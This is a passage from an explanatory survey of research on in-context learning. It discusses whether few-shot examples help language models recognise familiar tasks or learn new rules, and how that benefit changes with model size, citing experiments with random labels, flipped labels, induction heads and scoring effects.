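Xie and colleagues trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. When the training text had only one concept, leaving nothing to infer, extra examples didn't help. When the prompt used concepts absent from training, the models failed, as the account predicts.

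Few-shot prompts differ from most training text because they switch abruptly between subjects, such as from Einstein to Gandhi. Xie and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, a model that fits the training text perfectly will still approach the best possible predictions as examples accumulate. This holds if the evidence within each example outweighs the confusion caused by the switches.

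Their results on model size are harder to explain with the sharpening view. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the models scored as follows on 64-example prompts.

| Model | Parameters | Loss on new text (nats) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29M | 1.50 | 60.2 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85M | 1.33 | 81.2 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115M | 1.33 | 84.7 |
| LSTM (an older design) | 28M | 1.35 | 95.8 |

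From 29M to 85M parameters, the loss fell and accuracy rose, as we would expect if the larger model had learned to predict its training text better. From 85M to 115M, accuracy rose again but the loss didn't change, which Xie and colleagues take as a sign that size may help in-context learning in some further way. The evidence for this second gain is thin, because the error margins on the two accuracies overlap, and with a vocabulary of 150 tokens both models scored about 98%. Size also wasn't the only thing that mattered, since the LSTM had the fewest parameters and did best, perhaps because its design suits this kind of artificial text.

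Real models are at best approximately Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes research showing that language models violate the "martingale property", which is roughly that a Bayesian learner shouldn't expect its predictions to drift in a known direction as it sees more data of the same kind. This is evidence against exact Bayesian inference, but a model could still be recognising tasks by some cruder method.

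### Experiments with random labels

If examples only help a model recognise a task, it might not matter much whether their answers are right. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this with six models of 774M to 175B parameters, including GPT-3, using two methods of prediction for each. The 26 datasets covered tasks such as classifying sentiment, detecting hate speech and answering multiple-choice questions. They compared prompts containing examples, normally 16, with prompts containing none. The examples had either correct labels or labels picked at random from the possible answers.

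Random labels in the examples lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. The models still generally did better than they did without examples. A model that learned the task from the labels alone would have done no better than guessing.

Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with random sentences from news articles usually lowered them by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels in the usual way. Showing only inputs or only labels was little or no better than giving no examples. So the models were using the examples to identify the kind of input, the possible answers and the format. Most of their ability to match answers to inputs must have come from training.

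Stanford AI Lab connects these results to the Bayesian account. The labels are only one source of evidence about the task, so a model can often identify the task from the rest of the prompt. The lab also cites work by Razeghi and colleagues, who found that GPT-J, a 6B model, was more accurate on arithmetic problems whose numbers appeared more often in its training data. This suggests that GPT-J was relying on familiar material as well as on a general method.

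Min and colleagues concluded that their models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning a task means picking up which labels go with which inputs. In a looser sense the models did learn new tasks, because they adapted to the format and the possible answers and became more accurate.

The experiment's averages hide cases where labels mattered, such as a financial news dataset on which GPT-J lost nearly 14 points. The experiment also tested GPT-3 on only six of the datasets, so the evidence is weakest for the largest model. And the tasks were mostly standard ones that the models could easily have seen in training. In an artificial task that Stanford AI Lab describes, the pairing of inputs with labels did matter, and GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports. The lab suggests that a model might do this by combining familiar operations, such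 as swapping one set of labels for another. Later experiments with flipped labels directly test whether larger models will follow examples that contradict what they learned in training.

### Extrapolation directed by context

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues restated this view in 2025, calling what models do "context-directed extrapolation". The prompt directs the model to relevant patterns from training, and the model extends them to the new case. It can therefore handle problems it has not memorised, such as the sums that are always one too high, but it should do worse as tasks become less familiar.

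One of their examples is a set of planning puzzles about stacking coloured blocks. In a study they cite, GPT-4 solved up to 35.6% of the ordinary puzzles. When the researchers replaced words like "blue block" with unrelated ones but left the structure unchanged, GPT-4 solved 0% without examples and 2% with one. A planner that understood the structure should have coped much better with the new names.

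The same view might apply to models that have had post-training, which can often do a task from an instruction alone. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) trained 90 models to follow instructions, starting from base models such as the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA-2. The trained models tended to do well on the same tasks that their base models could do with examples in the prompt. Bigoulaeva et al. conclude that the original training data limits both kinds of model, and that greater scale makes models better at extracting what the data contains. The correlation is consistent with this but doesn't establish a limit, because some tasks may be easier than others for any model.

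The two views are close on the effect of size. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues accept the explanation that sudden new abilities appear when in-context learning, which becomes more powerful in larger models, is strong enough for a particular task. This is close to what Brown and colleagues claimed. The two views still differ on how far beyond the training data in-context learning can work. "Extrapolation" is rather too flexible a word here, because almost any success could count as extending some pattern from training. Proponents of the extrapolation view need to specify in advance which tasks are too far from the training data.

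### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

nost argued that small models have abilities that prompts fail to bring out but a little fine-tuning reveals. GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt did about as well on most tests as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, an older model 500 times smaller. But the smaller model usually had more examples to learn from, so this wasn't a fair comparison of prompting and fine-tuning.

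Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, compared the two methods more fairly by using the same models and the same number of examples for both. They gave each of seven OPT models, which range from 125M to 30B parameters and were trained on the same data, 16 examples, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. The main task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested the models on harder pairs that share most of their words but where the second sentence may not follow from the first, such as "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog."

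Fine-tuning and prompting both worked better in larger models. On the tricky sentence pairs, a 6.7B model fine-tuned on sixteen examples did about as well as a prompted 30B model. Sixteen examples seem too few to teach a model what it means for one sentence to follow from another, so the 6.7B model probably had much of the ability already and prompting didn't bring it out.

When Mosbach and colleagues chose the best version of each fine-tuned model without looking at its scores on the tricky pairs, fine-tuning led prompting by about 8 to 12 points at 6.7B and 13B, but the lead disappeared at 30B. Prompting seems to have caught up in the largest model, as we would expect if larger models make better use of examples, whether by learning from them or by recognising the task sooner. Results also differed widely between runs that used different sets of examples, so small gaps are weak evidence.

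Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash facts that no model could have seen before, either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. One set compared imaginary things, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the test was whether the model would then say that glon are less dangerous than femp. The prompting wasn't few-shot in the usual sense, since the prompt held all or a large part of the dataset.

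Putting facts in the prompt usually worked better than fine-tuning the model on them. In a test about fictional celebrities, the model saw each name followed by a description and then had to give the name from the description. It was almost always right when the facts were in its prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The prompt's advantage was smaller on a large set of facts about 110 invented categories, and nearly vanished when the model had to infer everything about a category from a single fact. Lampinen and colleagues also had a model draw inferences from the facts in context and added those inferences to the training data. This greatly improved fine-tuning, which often did better than prompting as a result.

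These results rule out the most extreme version of the sharpening view, that a prompt only points to something the model already knows, because the facts about femp and glon came from the prompt. But reversing a comparison is common in ordinary text, so the model may have applied a familiar skill to new information. The study tested only one model, so it can't show whether larger models do this better.

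### The forecast of "banal" larger models

In 2021, nost predicted that future language models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with text, and people would make wonderful things with them, but they wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. nost expected them to remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning and wrote that "little will come of it".

By late 2026, AI has had the large impact that was forecast, but the forecast about reasoning has clearly failed. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These abilities are hard to see as cleaner versions of something GPT-2 could already do.

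But the forecast's failure doesn't show what size alone contributed. The argument was about making text predictors larger, and developers have since changed much else. They train models with rewards for correct answers, let them reason at length before replying, give them tools and the chance to check their work, and use different training data. A leading model of 2026 differs from GPT-2 in all these ways, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of size from the rest. Testing the narrower claim, that adding parameters mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, requires comparing models of different sizes within a single family.

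## Whether the benefit of examples grows with model size

A larger model can do better on few-shot tasks because it gains more from the examples, or because it would have done better even without them. In the GPT-3 results, performance rose more steeply with the number of examples for larger models, which suggested that they gain more. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic instead compared models of different sizes by their loss on ordinary text, and found that context reduced the loss by nearly the same amount for all of them.

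### The in-context learning score

Text usually gets easier to predict as it goes on. By the 500th token of a document, a model has seen the topic, the style and many of the names. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used this to measure how much a model gets out of context. If $L(N,t)$ is the average loss of a model with $N$ parameters on the $t$-th token of a document, their in-context learning score is

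$$S(N) = L(N,500) - L(N,50)$$

The score is negative for any model that uses context, because the loss falls as the text goes on. The paper starts at the 50th token because the language and kind of document are clear by then, but it acknowledges that both token positions are somewhat arbitrary.

The score was about −0.4 nats for nearly every model they trained, from tiny two-layer models to one with 13B parameters. Only single-layer models benefited much less. The benefit also varied only slightly with size when they tried other pairs of positions, and for some pairs the small models benefited slightly more.

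The larger models still predicted better at every position. But they gained their whole lead very early, most of it within the first ten tokens, and after that the loss of large and small models fell by about the same amount. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the early lead is partly because larger models have learned more about the world. A model that has learned the Harry Potter books well can predict much of what follows from just "Mr and Mrs Dursley, of number four", while a model that hasn't must get the names from the text.

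Larger models therefore gain more from context than smaller ones when we measure from the first token, but about the same when we measure from the 50th. This matches the results on removing inserted symbols, where most of GPT-3's lead over the 13B model came with the first example.

### Induction heads

Olsson and colleagues suspect that models of every size owe most of this benefit to the same simple mechanism, which they call an induction head. Most language models contain many attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is one that continues repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, the induction head makes "Dursley" more probable as the next word. It can find "Dursley" because a head in an earlier layer has already marked each token with the token before it. This works for any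 pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

Induction heads form abruptly early in training, and the benefit of context grows over the same period from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. One-layer models can't form these heads, because the mechanism needs one head to build on the output of another. When the researchers changed the design so that a single layer was enough, one-layer models improved as well. In small attention-only models, switching off the induction heads removed almost all the benefit. The researchers did not run this test on their largest models, so the evidence for those models is mostly correlational.

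In the 13B model, some induction heads did more than copy. One matched words across English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. On each new line, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type.

That is close to a few-shot task. It also shows how one mechanism could help a larger model more, because the head can only match one month with another if the rest of the model represents them as similar. A larger model probably represents such similarities for more kinds of things.

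### From loss to accuracy

The constant score and GPT-3's steeper curves can both be right, because equal gains in loss can produce unequal gains in accuracy. Lowering the loss by 0.4 nats multiplies the probability of the right answer by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.49. Suppose that examples do this for two models:

| | Probability without examples | Probability with examples | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
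| Small model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 10 |
| Large model | 0.50 | 0.75 | 25 |

If the program samples answers at a temperature of 1, these probabilities are also the expected accuracies. The larger model's accuracy would then rise two and a half times as much as the smaller model's, although their losses fell by the same amount.

Neither accuracy nor loss is a neutral measure of how much examples help, so the equal gains in loss don't show that the two models benefited equally. On the Bayesian account of few-shot prompting, evidence multiplies odds. The examples multiply the small model's odds of giving the right answer by 1.7 (from 1:4 to 3:7) and the large model's by 3 (from 1:1 to 3:1), so by this measure the large model benefited more. Loss also leaves strong models little room to improve, since a model that already gives the right answer a probability of 0.80 can reduce its loss by at most 0.22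 nats.

Late-token loss on ordinary text also measures something different from few-shot performance. Later tokens in a novel are easier to predict largely because names and phrases recur. In a few-shot prompt, the model may have to work out how each input relates to its answer, which matters little for predicting ordinary text. Larger models could be much better at this without a noticeable change in average loss. Olsson and colleagues note that their measure "fails to isolate specific behaviors of interest". Their result shows that a general benefit of context hardly depends on model size, but it leaves open whether the few-shot gain does.

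### Scoring whole answers

Many tests count an answer as correct only if all of it is right. Suppose a model has to give a four-digit sum and gets each digit right 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets the whole sum right only $0.60^4$, or 13%, of the time. A model that gets 95% of digits right gets 81% of sums right.

Scoring whole sums instead of individual digits can also distort the few-shot gain. Suppose examples raise each model's accuracy per digit by five points, from 60% to 65% in a small model and from 90% to 95% in a large one. On sums with four-digit answers, the small model's score rises from 13% to 18%, while the large model's rises from 66% to 81%. The large model appears to gain about three times as much from the examples, although both models gained the same amount per digit.

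Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many abilities which seem to appear suddenly in large models are products of scoring that gives credit only when the whole answer is correct. Such scoring is still reasonable, since a sum with one wrong digit is useless to most people, but a steeper curve on such a test is weak evidence that the larger model learned more from its prompt.

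### Ceilings

Ceiling effects distort the comparison in the other direction, because strong models have less room to improve and can appear to make little use of their examples. One remedy is to measure the share of errors that the examples remove. If examples raise a model's accuracy from 90% to 95%, the gain is only five points, but they remove half of its errors.

Whether larger or smaller models benefit more can depend on how the benefit is measured. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) includes a table of published claims about which models benefit most from various methods. One concerns training models to follow instructions, which added more points to an 8B model's score than to a 540B model's but removed a larger share of the 540B model's errors.

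### Studies in which larger models gained more

Tests of much smaller models give some support to the GPT-3 result. In *Small Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) surveyed models of 100M to 5B parameters, most of them base models, and tested a selection on eight sets of questions about common sense and academic subjects. Five examples raised accuracy by 2.1% on average, and the gain tended to grow with model size. Google's Gemma 2 gained the most, at 4.8%, while LaMini lost more than 2%. Some of the smallest models did worse with examples than without.

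Examples helped nearly every model on ARC Challenge, a set of hard science questions, but made little difference on HellaSwag and PIQA, which are easier. The trend with model size is small, since the average gain was only two points, and it could partly reflect differences in training because the models came from many developers.

The best recent evidence comes from models that read images as well as text. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the Qwen3-VL family. In every task except counting, at least half of the images were ordinary. The others contradicted patterns a model would have learned in training, for example by showing a peacock with three legs. Models often answer that this peacock has two legs, apparently because birds do. The few-shot examples were other images from the same task, with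 the right answers.

The table shows how many points of accuracy 16 examples added, over both kinds of image.

| Task | 4B | 8B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting an animal's legs | 6.0 | 6.0 | 20.7 | 18.1 |
| Naming an animal's colour | 1.5 | 6.0 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Naming a road sign's shape | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| Saying which way an object faces | 7.2 | −3.5 | 6.7 | 15.2 |
| Saying where one object is relative to another | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 8.2 |

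The 235B model gained more from examples than the 8B model on every task, though the 32B model gained slightly more than the 235B model on counting and colour. The 8B model got worse at judging direction with examples.

On the altered images, 16 examples raised the 235B model's accuracy by 27.2 points and the 32B model's by 15.1. On the ordinary images, the 235B model gained only 2.9 points and the 32B model lost 1.6, because both were already near maximum accuracy. An experimenter who used only the ordinary images could have concluded that large models ignore their examples.

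These results are stronger evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, but they may reflect abilities the models already had more than new ones. Wang and colleagues also asked models to count between 8 and 16 simple shapes, a hard task for such models. Examples didn't reliably help, and for some numbers of shapes they lowered accuracy. The researchers conclude that examples can steer a model towards an ability it already has but don't reliably strengthen a weak one. So the larger models may have gained more because they already had better visual abilities, which the examples prompted them to use.

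The benefit of examples also varies among models of similar size. Wang and colleagues compared five models of roughly 30B parameters from different families, and the gains from adding 16 examples ranged from 9.7 points for Qwen3-VL 32B to 30.3 for Qwen3.5 27B. That range is wider than the range across sizes on any one task in the table. Qwen3.5 gained more partly because it started at 44.1% and had more room to improve than Qwen3-VL, which started at 69.9%.

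### Studies in which weaker models gained more

On mathematics problems, recent strong models seem to need no examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, and the few-shot prompts added worked solutions, usually eight.

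The strong models did about as well or better without examples once the researchers corrected a scoring problem. Common scoring programs took the last number in a reply as the answer, but models without examples often put the answer in a box, as instructed, and the programs could miss it. The examples had seemed to help largely because they got the models to write answers in a form the programs could read.

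Some weaker models did benefit from examples after the correction. Examples clearly helped LLaMA3.2-1B but not the 3B model from the same family, so in this case the gain shrank with size. They also helped LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B, which are larger but older, while the newer Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without them. A model's existing mathematical ability seems to have mattered more than its number of parameters.

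The strong models may have hardly used the examples. Replacing half the text in the worked solutions with "XXX" made little difference to most scores, and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes did slightly better with the damaged versions. Solutions written by more capable models, including DeepSeek-R1, generally helped more than the standard ones, but they rarely beat using no examples. Cheng and colleagues think strong models mostly follow the instruction and ignore the rest. This fits the idea that an example helps only if it shows something the model would not have done anyway.

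Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, found the same pattern in text classification. They tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B on five datasets, with no examples and with four, and had each model answer either directly or after reasoning step by step. Qwen3-8B gained more points from the examples in eight of the ten comparisons. When the models answered directly on a test of irony in tweets, four examples raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 49.1% to 61.7% and GPT-5.2's from 85.4% to 86.7%.

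GPT-5.2 had much less room to improve, so the share of errors removed is a fairer comparison. On the irony test, the examples removed about 25% of Qwen3-8B's errors and 9% of GPT-5.2's. They still removed a larger share of Qwen3-8B's errors in seven of the ten comparisons, so GPT-5.2's limited room to improve explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

On a sarcasm test with two possible answers, Qwen3-8B scored 32.1% without examples, well below chance. A model can only do that badly if it heavily favors the wrong answer or often fails to give a usable one. Four examples raised its score by nearly 12 points, but they could have done so by correcting either problem, without teaching the model anything about sarcasm. The two models also come from different developers, so the study can't isolate the effect of size.

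*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) reports the largest reversal, in which a smaller model overtook a larger one when both were given examples. Five models sorted 200 news articles into four categories and were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed cases and false alarms. With two examples, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.525 to 0.866, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.907 to 0.635.

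A ceiling could explain a small gain, but not a loss of this size. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that a few examples disrupt a model that can already do the task, perhaps by prompting it to deliberate. The prompt design may also have contributed, since two examples can't show all four categories and the larger model may have become less likely to choose the missing ones. Its score recovered to about 0.78 with five or eight examples, still well below its starting point. The smaller model's score dropped sharply to 0.553 with eight. Neither model seems to learn steadily from added examples, and a single test with 200 articles and a fixed pool of examples can't establish a general pattern.

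This study had a scoring problem too. With five examples, the original scoring program could not parse 76% of the 70B model's answers and gave it an F1 of 0.256. A better program gave the same model 0.785. The scoring error was about twice the largest real drop in the experiment.

### When the first examples do harm

San Joaquin and Haroen (2022) had reported something similar in *Understanding How Model Size Affects Few-shot Instruction Prompting*. They wrote 300 questions about opposites. Each question marked an adjective in a sentence, and the model had to choose between two versions of the sentence, A and B, one of which replaced the adjective with its opposite. They tested four OPT models, from 125M to 2.7B parameters, and four sizes of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with post-training.

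Without examples, accuracy hardly varied with size. With one or two, the larger InstructGPT models tended to do worse than the smaller ones, and the largest did worst. Using ten examples generally weakened this trend, and the largest OPT model was the best in its family only with ten. So the larger models seemed to gain more from additional examples, but only after the first ones had hurt their performance.

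San Joaquin and Haroen think larger models have memorised more ordinary sentences and need more examples to stop favouring them. A sentence with the opposite adjective often sounds odd, as in "rick grew up in a untroubled household".

Another possible explanation is that the models copied answers from the examples. In the paper's sample prompt, the only example has the answer B, and the model then wrongly answers B to the next question. An induction head would encourage this error because "B" followed "Output:" in the example. But small models have induction heads too, so copying alone wouldn't explain why the larger ones did worse.

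Sometimes the benefit of examples shows no visible trend with model size. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested 20 models on very simple instructions, with no examples and with three. Twelve of the models gave more acceptable answers with examples. Within the Qwen family, the 1.5B, 3B, 32B and 72B models benefited, but the 0.5B, 7B and 14B models did not.

### Why the results conflict

The findings probably conflict in part because examples can help in more than one way. They can supply something a model lacks, such as the required format or a method for solving the problem, which should help weak models more because they lack more. Examples can also direct a model to abilities it already has, and this should help more as models get stronger and have more abilities to use.

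Other kinds of help show the same split. Outside information made up for what small models didn't know, while methods that relied on a model's own work helped large models more. The table in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* includes a study of factual questions in which retrieved documents helped the smaller models most. GenRead, in which a model first writes its own background passage, helped GPT-3 but not the smaller models. Another study had models answer arithmetic problems several times and take the most common answer, which added 3 to 6 points at 20B parameters and 9 to 23 at 137B and 175B.

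Post-training may explain more of it. GPT-3 and most of the models in Lu and colleagues' survey were base models, and in both cases larger models tended to gain more from examples. The studies by Cheng, Guo and Dwivedi used models trained to follow instructions. A strong model of this kind can usually infer the task from the instruction, so examples add less. The image study doesn't fit this explanation neatly, but its altered images made the instruction misleadingly easy to answer from memory.

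On the evidence so far, larger models often gain more from examples than smaller ones when the task is unclear without examples and the larger models are able to do it, but they often gain less when the instruction is enough. These findings don't show whether a larger model benefits more from each example once the task is clear.

### A test that could settle the question

A better experiment would use a single model family, preferably base models in at least five or six sizes, and give every model the same prompts. The tasks would need to be unfamiliar, for instance with randomly generated rules, so that a larger model couldn't do better just by having seen more of them in training. They would also need to be hard enough that even the largest model stays well below a perfect score when given the most examples.

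Every prompt, including the one with no examples, should state the format and the possible answers. Otherwise the first example could produce a large gain just by showing what an answer looks like. The experimenters should also repeat each test with many sets of examples, since one unlucky set can reverse a result.

To test whether larger models benefit more from examples, researchers could report the loss on the correct answer as well as accuracy, at each number of examples. Suppose that going from one example to 32 lowers the loss by 0.4 nats in both a 1B and a 30B model, while accuracy rises more in the larger one. The larger model's advantage would then mostly be a higher starting point, and its accuracy would rise faster because of how probabilities are converted into scores. If the loss instead fell by 0.4 nats in the small model and 0.8 in the large one, with neither near its limit,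 that would be much stronger evidence that the larger model gained more from the same examples.

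## Whether larger models learn new rules or recognise familiar tasks

A model that labels film reviews correctly after a few examples may have learned the rule from them, or it may have already learned during training what "positive" means. To tell these apart, researchers write examples that contradict what the model learned in training, then check whether its answers follow the examples or the training.

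### The flipped-label test

Suppose a prompt labels every good review "negative" and every bad one "positive":

> Review: a warm and funny film. Label: negative. Review: two hours I will never get back. Label: positive. Review: the whole cast is superb. Label:

A model that learns its rule from the examples will answer "negative", while one that uses them only to identify the task as sentiment classification will answer "positive".

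The two views also suggest opposite effects of size. If larger models learn better from examples, they should follow the reversed labels more often. If they mainly draw more reliably on their training, they should follow the reversed labels less often, since they have presumably formed a stronger association between praise and the word "positive".

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, ran this test on models from OpenAI and Google. They used six tasks with two possible labels each, such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Each prompt had 16 examples of each label. They flipped a growing share of the example labels, from none to all, but always scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the flipping keeps its usual accuracy, while one that follows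 the reversed rule falls below 50%. For example, a model that normally gets 90% right would get 10% if it reversed every answer.

With no labels flipped, larger models did better. As the share of flipped labels rose, the accuracy of small models stayed fairly flat and often remained at or above 50%, while the accuracy of the largest models fell far below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a version of InstructGPT, dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was reversing most of its answers. Google's PaLM models dropped as low as 31%.

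PaLM gives the best evidence about size, because its 8B, 62B and 540B versions had the same training data and method. OpenAI had not published the sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models, so Wei and colleagues had to assume their order. The GPT-3 results don't fit well with the claim that larger models learn new rules, because even the 175B version only fell to about chance and never followed the reversed rule. Wei and colleagues respond by counting every GPT-3 model as "small", which is circular, since the only reason to call a 175B model small is that it fails the test.

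Post-training also changed the results. No version of Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM with further training on instructions, scored below chance, even with every label flipped. Wei and colleagues conclude that this training made the models rely more on the usual meanings of the labels. That isn't obviously a defect, since a user whose examples are all mislabelled has probably made a mistake. But text-davinci-002 had also been trained on instructions and readily reversed its answers, so the effect may depend on the kind of post-training.

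### Labels with no meaning

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". These words neither conflict with what the model learned in training nor indicate the right answer, so the model can only learn which label goes with which kind of input from the examples.

All the models tended to do worse than with ordinary labels, but the drop was much larger for small models. The size at which performance improved depended on the task. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the 8B and 62B PaLM models were at about chance and the 540B model was well above it. On hate speech, PaLM improved at 62B. On easier tasks, including film reviews, even small models did better than chance without needing many examples.

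Adding examples also helped the larger models more. This is some evidence that each further example helps a larger model more once the task is clear, a question the previous section left open. However, Wei and colleagues measured only accuracy, which can exaggerate the difference.

Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM on this version of the test. The 8B Flan-PaLM model scored 9.6 points higher than the 8B PaLM model and almost matched the 62B PaLM model. So the same post-training that made models worse at reversing old labels made them better at learning new ones.

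In the most abstract test, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000. A hidden linear rule sorted the lists into two classes, and the labels were again meaningless. Knowledge of language is little use for learning such a rule. With 32 examples, the largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points, and none of the smaller ones beat guessing by more than 9. Even a good statistical method would make mistakes, because 32 examples don't determine 16 unknown weights exactly. The result suggests that a large enough model can learn something about such a rule from examples, though not very accurately.

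### Measuring recognition and learning separately

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure task recognition and task learning separately. They used 16 classification datasets and gave each model three kinds of prompt.

| Condition | Labels in the examples | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Correct, in ordinary words | Recognition and learning |
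| Random | Ordinary words, picked at random | Recognition only |
| Abstract | Numbers, letters or symbols, paired consistently with the categories | Learning only |

In the abstract condition, they also removed any wording that described the task. They found that models associate "0" with negative sentiment, so they drew a new pairing of numbers and categories for every prompt.

The models were GPT-3 from 350M to 175B parameters, LLaMA from 7B to 65B and OPT from 350M to 66B. With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest models could recognise tasks to some extent. With eight examples, the 350M version of GPT-3 scored about 10 points above guessing and the 350M version of OPT about 5 points above.

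With abstract labels, the small models did about equally badly however many examples they had, while the large ones did much better and kept improving as examples were added. With 16 examples, GPT-3 175B and OPT-66B did as well with arbitrary numbers as with the correct words. LLaMA-65B showed the same trend but still did worse with the numbers. Pan and colleagues conclude that models of every size can recognise tasks, but that learning depends on scale.

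This helps explain the earlier finding that random labels do little harm. Pan and colleagues point out that most of those experiments used 16 examples and models with 13B parameters or fewer. The gap between correct and random labels widened when larger models were given more examples.

Performance with random labels stays flat as models get larger, but this is hard to interpret because two effects could be roughly cancelling out. Larger models may be getting better at recognising the task and also more confused by the wrong labels. Random labels are misleading as well as uninformative, so a model that pays more attention to labels should do worse with them.

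GPT-3 175B learned arbitrary labels well in this experiment but couldn't reverse familiar ones in Wei and colleagues' test, probably because a new name for a category is easier to pick up than a reversal of an old one. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared their two tests directly, with models almost always scoring higher with the labels "foo" and "bar" than with flipped labels.

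The effect of size also depended on task difficulty. Accuracy with abstract labels rose steeply with size on sentiment tasks, but less so on judging whether one sentence follows from another. A model that can't reliably detect praise gains little from learning which number stands for it. Pan and colleagues also concede that their large models may be matching the examples to concepts from training, which they say could count as "an advanced form of 'task recognition'". The experiment shows that larger models make more use of the pairing between inputs and labels, but it can't show that the rule is new to them.

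### Why larger models might be easier to mislead

If larger models rely more on the labels in a prompt, they should also be more vulnerable to wrong ones. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation. In this theory, a small model can represent only the most important features of its input. A large model represents more features, including some that are irrelevant to the task, and each extra feature adds some noise.

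They work this out for a very simple model, with one layer and one attention head. Each task is a linear regression, in which the model has to predict a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. The inputs vary a lot in some directions and only a little in others. Shi and colleagues represent model size by $r$, the number of directions the model can use (technically, the rank of one of its matrices), and prove that the best model of size $r$ keeps the $r$ directions with the most variation. If the prompts used in training were long, its expected error on a new prompt with $M$ examples is approximately

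$$\text{error} \approx U + \frac{(r+1)S + rU + r\sigma^2}{M}$$

Here $S$ is the signal strength in the directions the model uses, $U$ is the signal strength in the directions it misses, and $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the example labels. A larger model misses less, so $U$ falls, but the noise term $r\sigma^2$ grows with $r$.

Suppose everything relevant to a task lies in four directions, so models with $r = 4$ and $r = 12$ both have $S = 1$ and $U = 0$. With 16 examples, the errors are as follows.

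| | No label noise | Label noise of 1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, r = 4 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Large model, r = 12 | 0.81 | 1.56 | 0.75 |

The same noise adds three times as much error to the larger model. The larger model does worse even with clean labels, because with so few examples it also fits chance patterns in the eight irrelevant directions. Both problems shrink as examples are added, and with 160 examples every figure in the table would be a tenth as large. On a task that needed all 12 directions, the small model would miss part of the signal however many examples it had.

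A second setting uses a two-layer model whose size is its number of attention heads. The label depends on whether two hidden features agree. Here too, the best small model is a cut-down copy of the best large one. In the paper's example, where two of eight features are important, the small model takes in half as much noise as the large one, measured by average squared size.

Shi and colleagues then tested Llama models of up to 70B parameters on five language tasks. The larger models were more accurate with correct labels but lost more accuracy as labels were flipped. The effect was at least as strong in base models as in chat models. When the input included an irrelevant sentence, the 13B model's attention stayed mostly on the relevant one, while the 70B model attended to both.

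The theory leaves out most of what makes up a language model. Its models have one or two layers and are trained specifically for in-context tasks, and their size is measured by a proxy rather than by parameter count. The theory also describes the best possible model of each size, which training may not find.

The noise in the theory's formula is random, as when a careless annotator mislabels some of the reviews. The flipped-label test instead reverses every label, so its examples follow a consistent rule. In the regression setting, reversing all the labels produces another task of the same kind, with every weight's sign changed, and a small model would follow it as readily as the original. The theory therefore gives a reason why larger models might suffer more from a few wrong labels, but it doesn't explain why small language models fail to follow a consistent reversal, because nothing in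 its small models favours the usual meaning of a label.

### Switching during training

All these experiments tested each model once, after training. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested models many times during training and found that a single test can be misleading. They used OLMo3 (7B and 32B parameters) and Apertus (8B and 70B), whose developers released copies saved throughout training.

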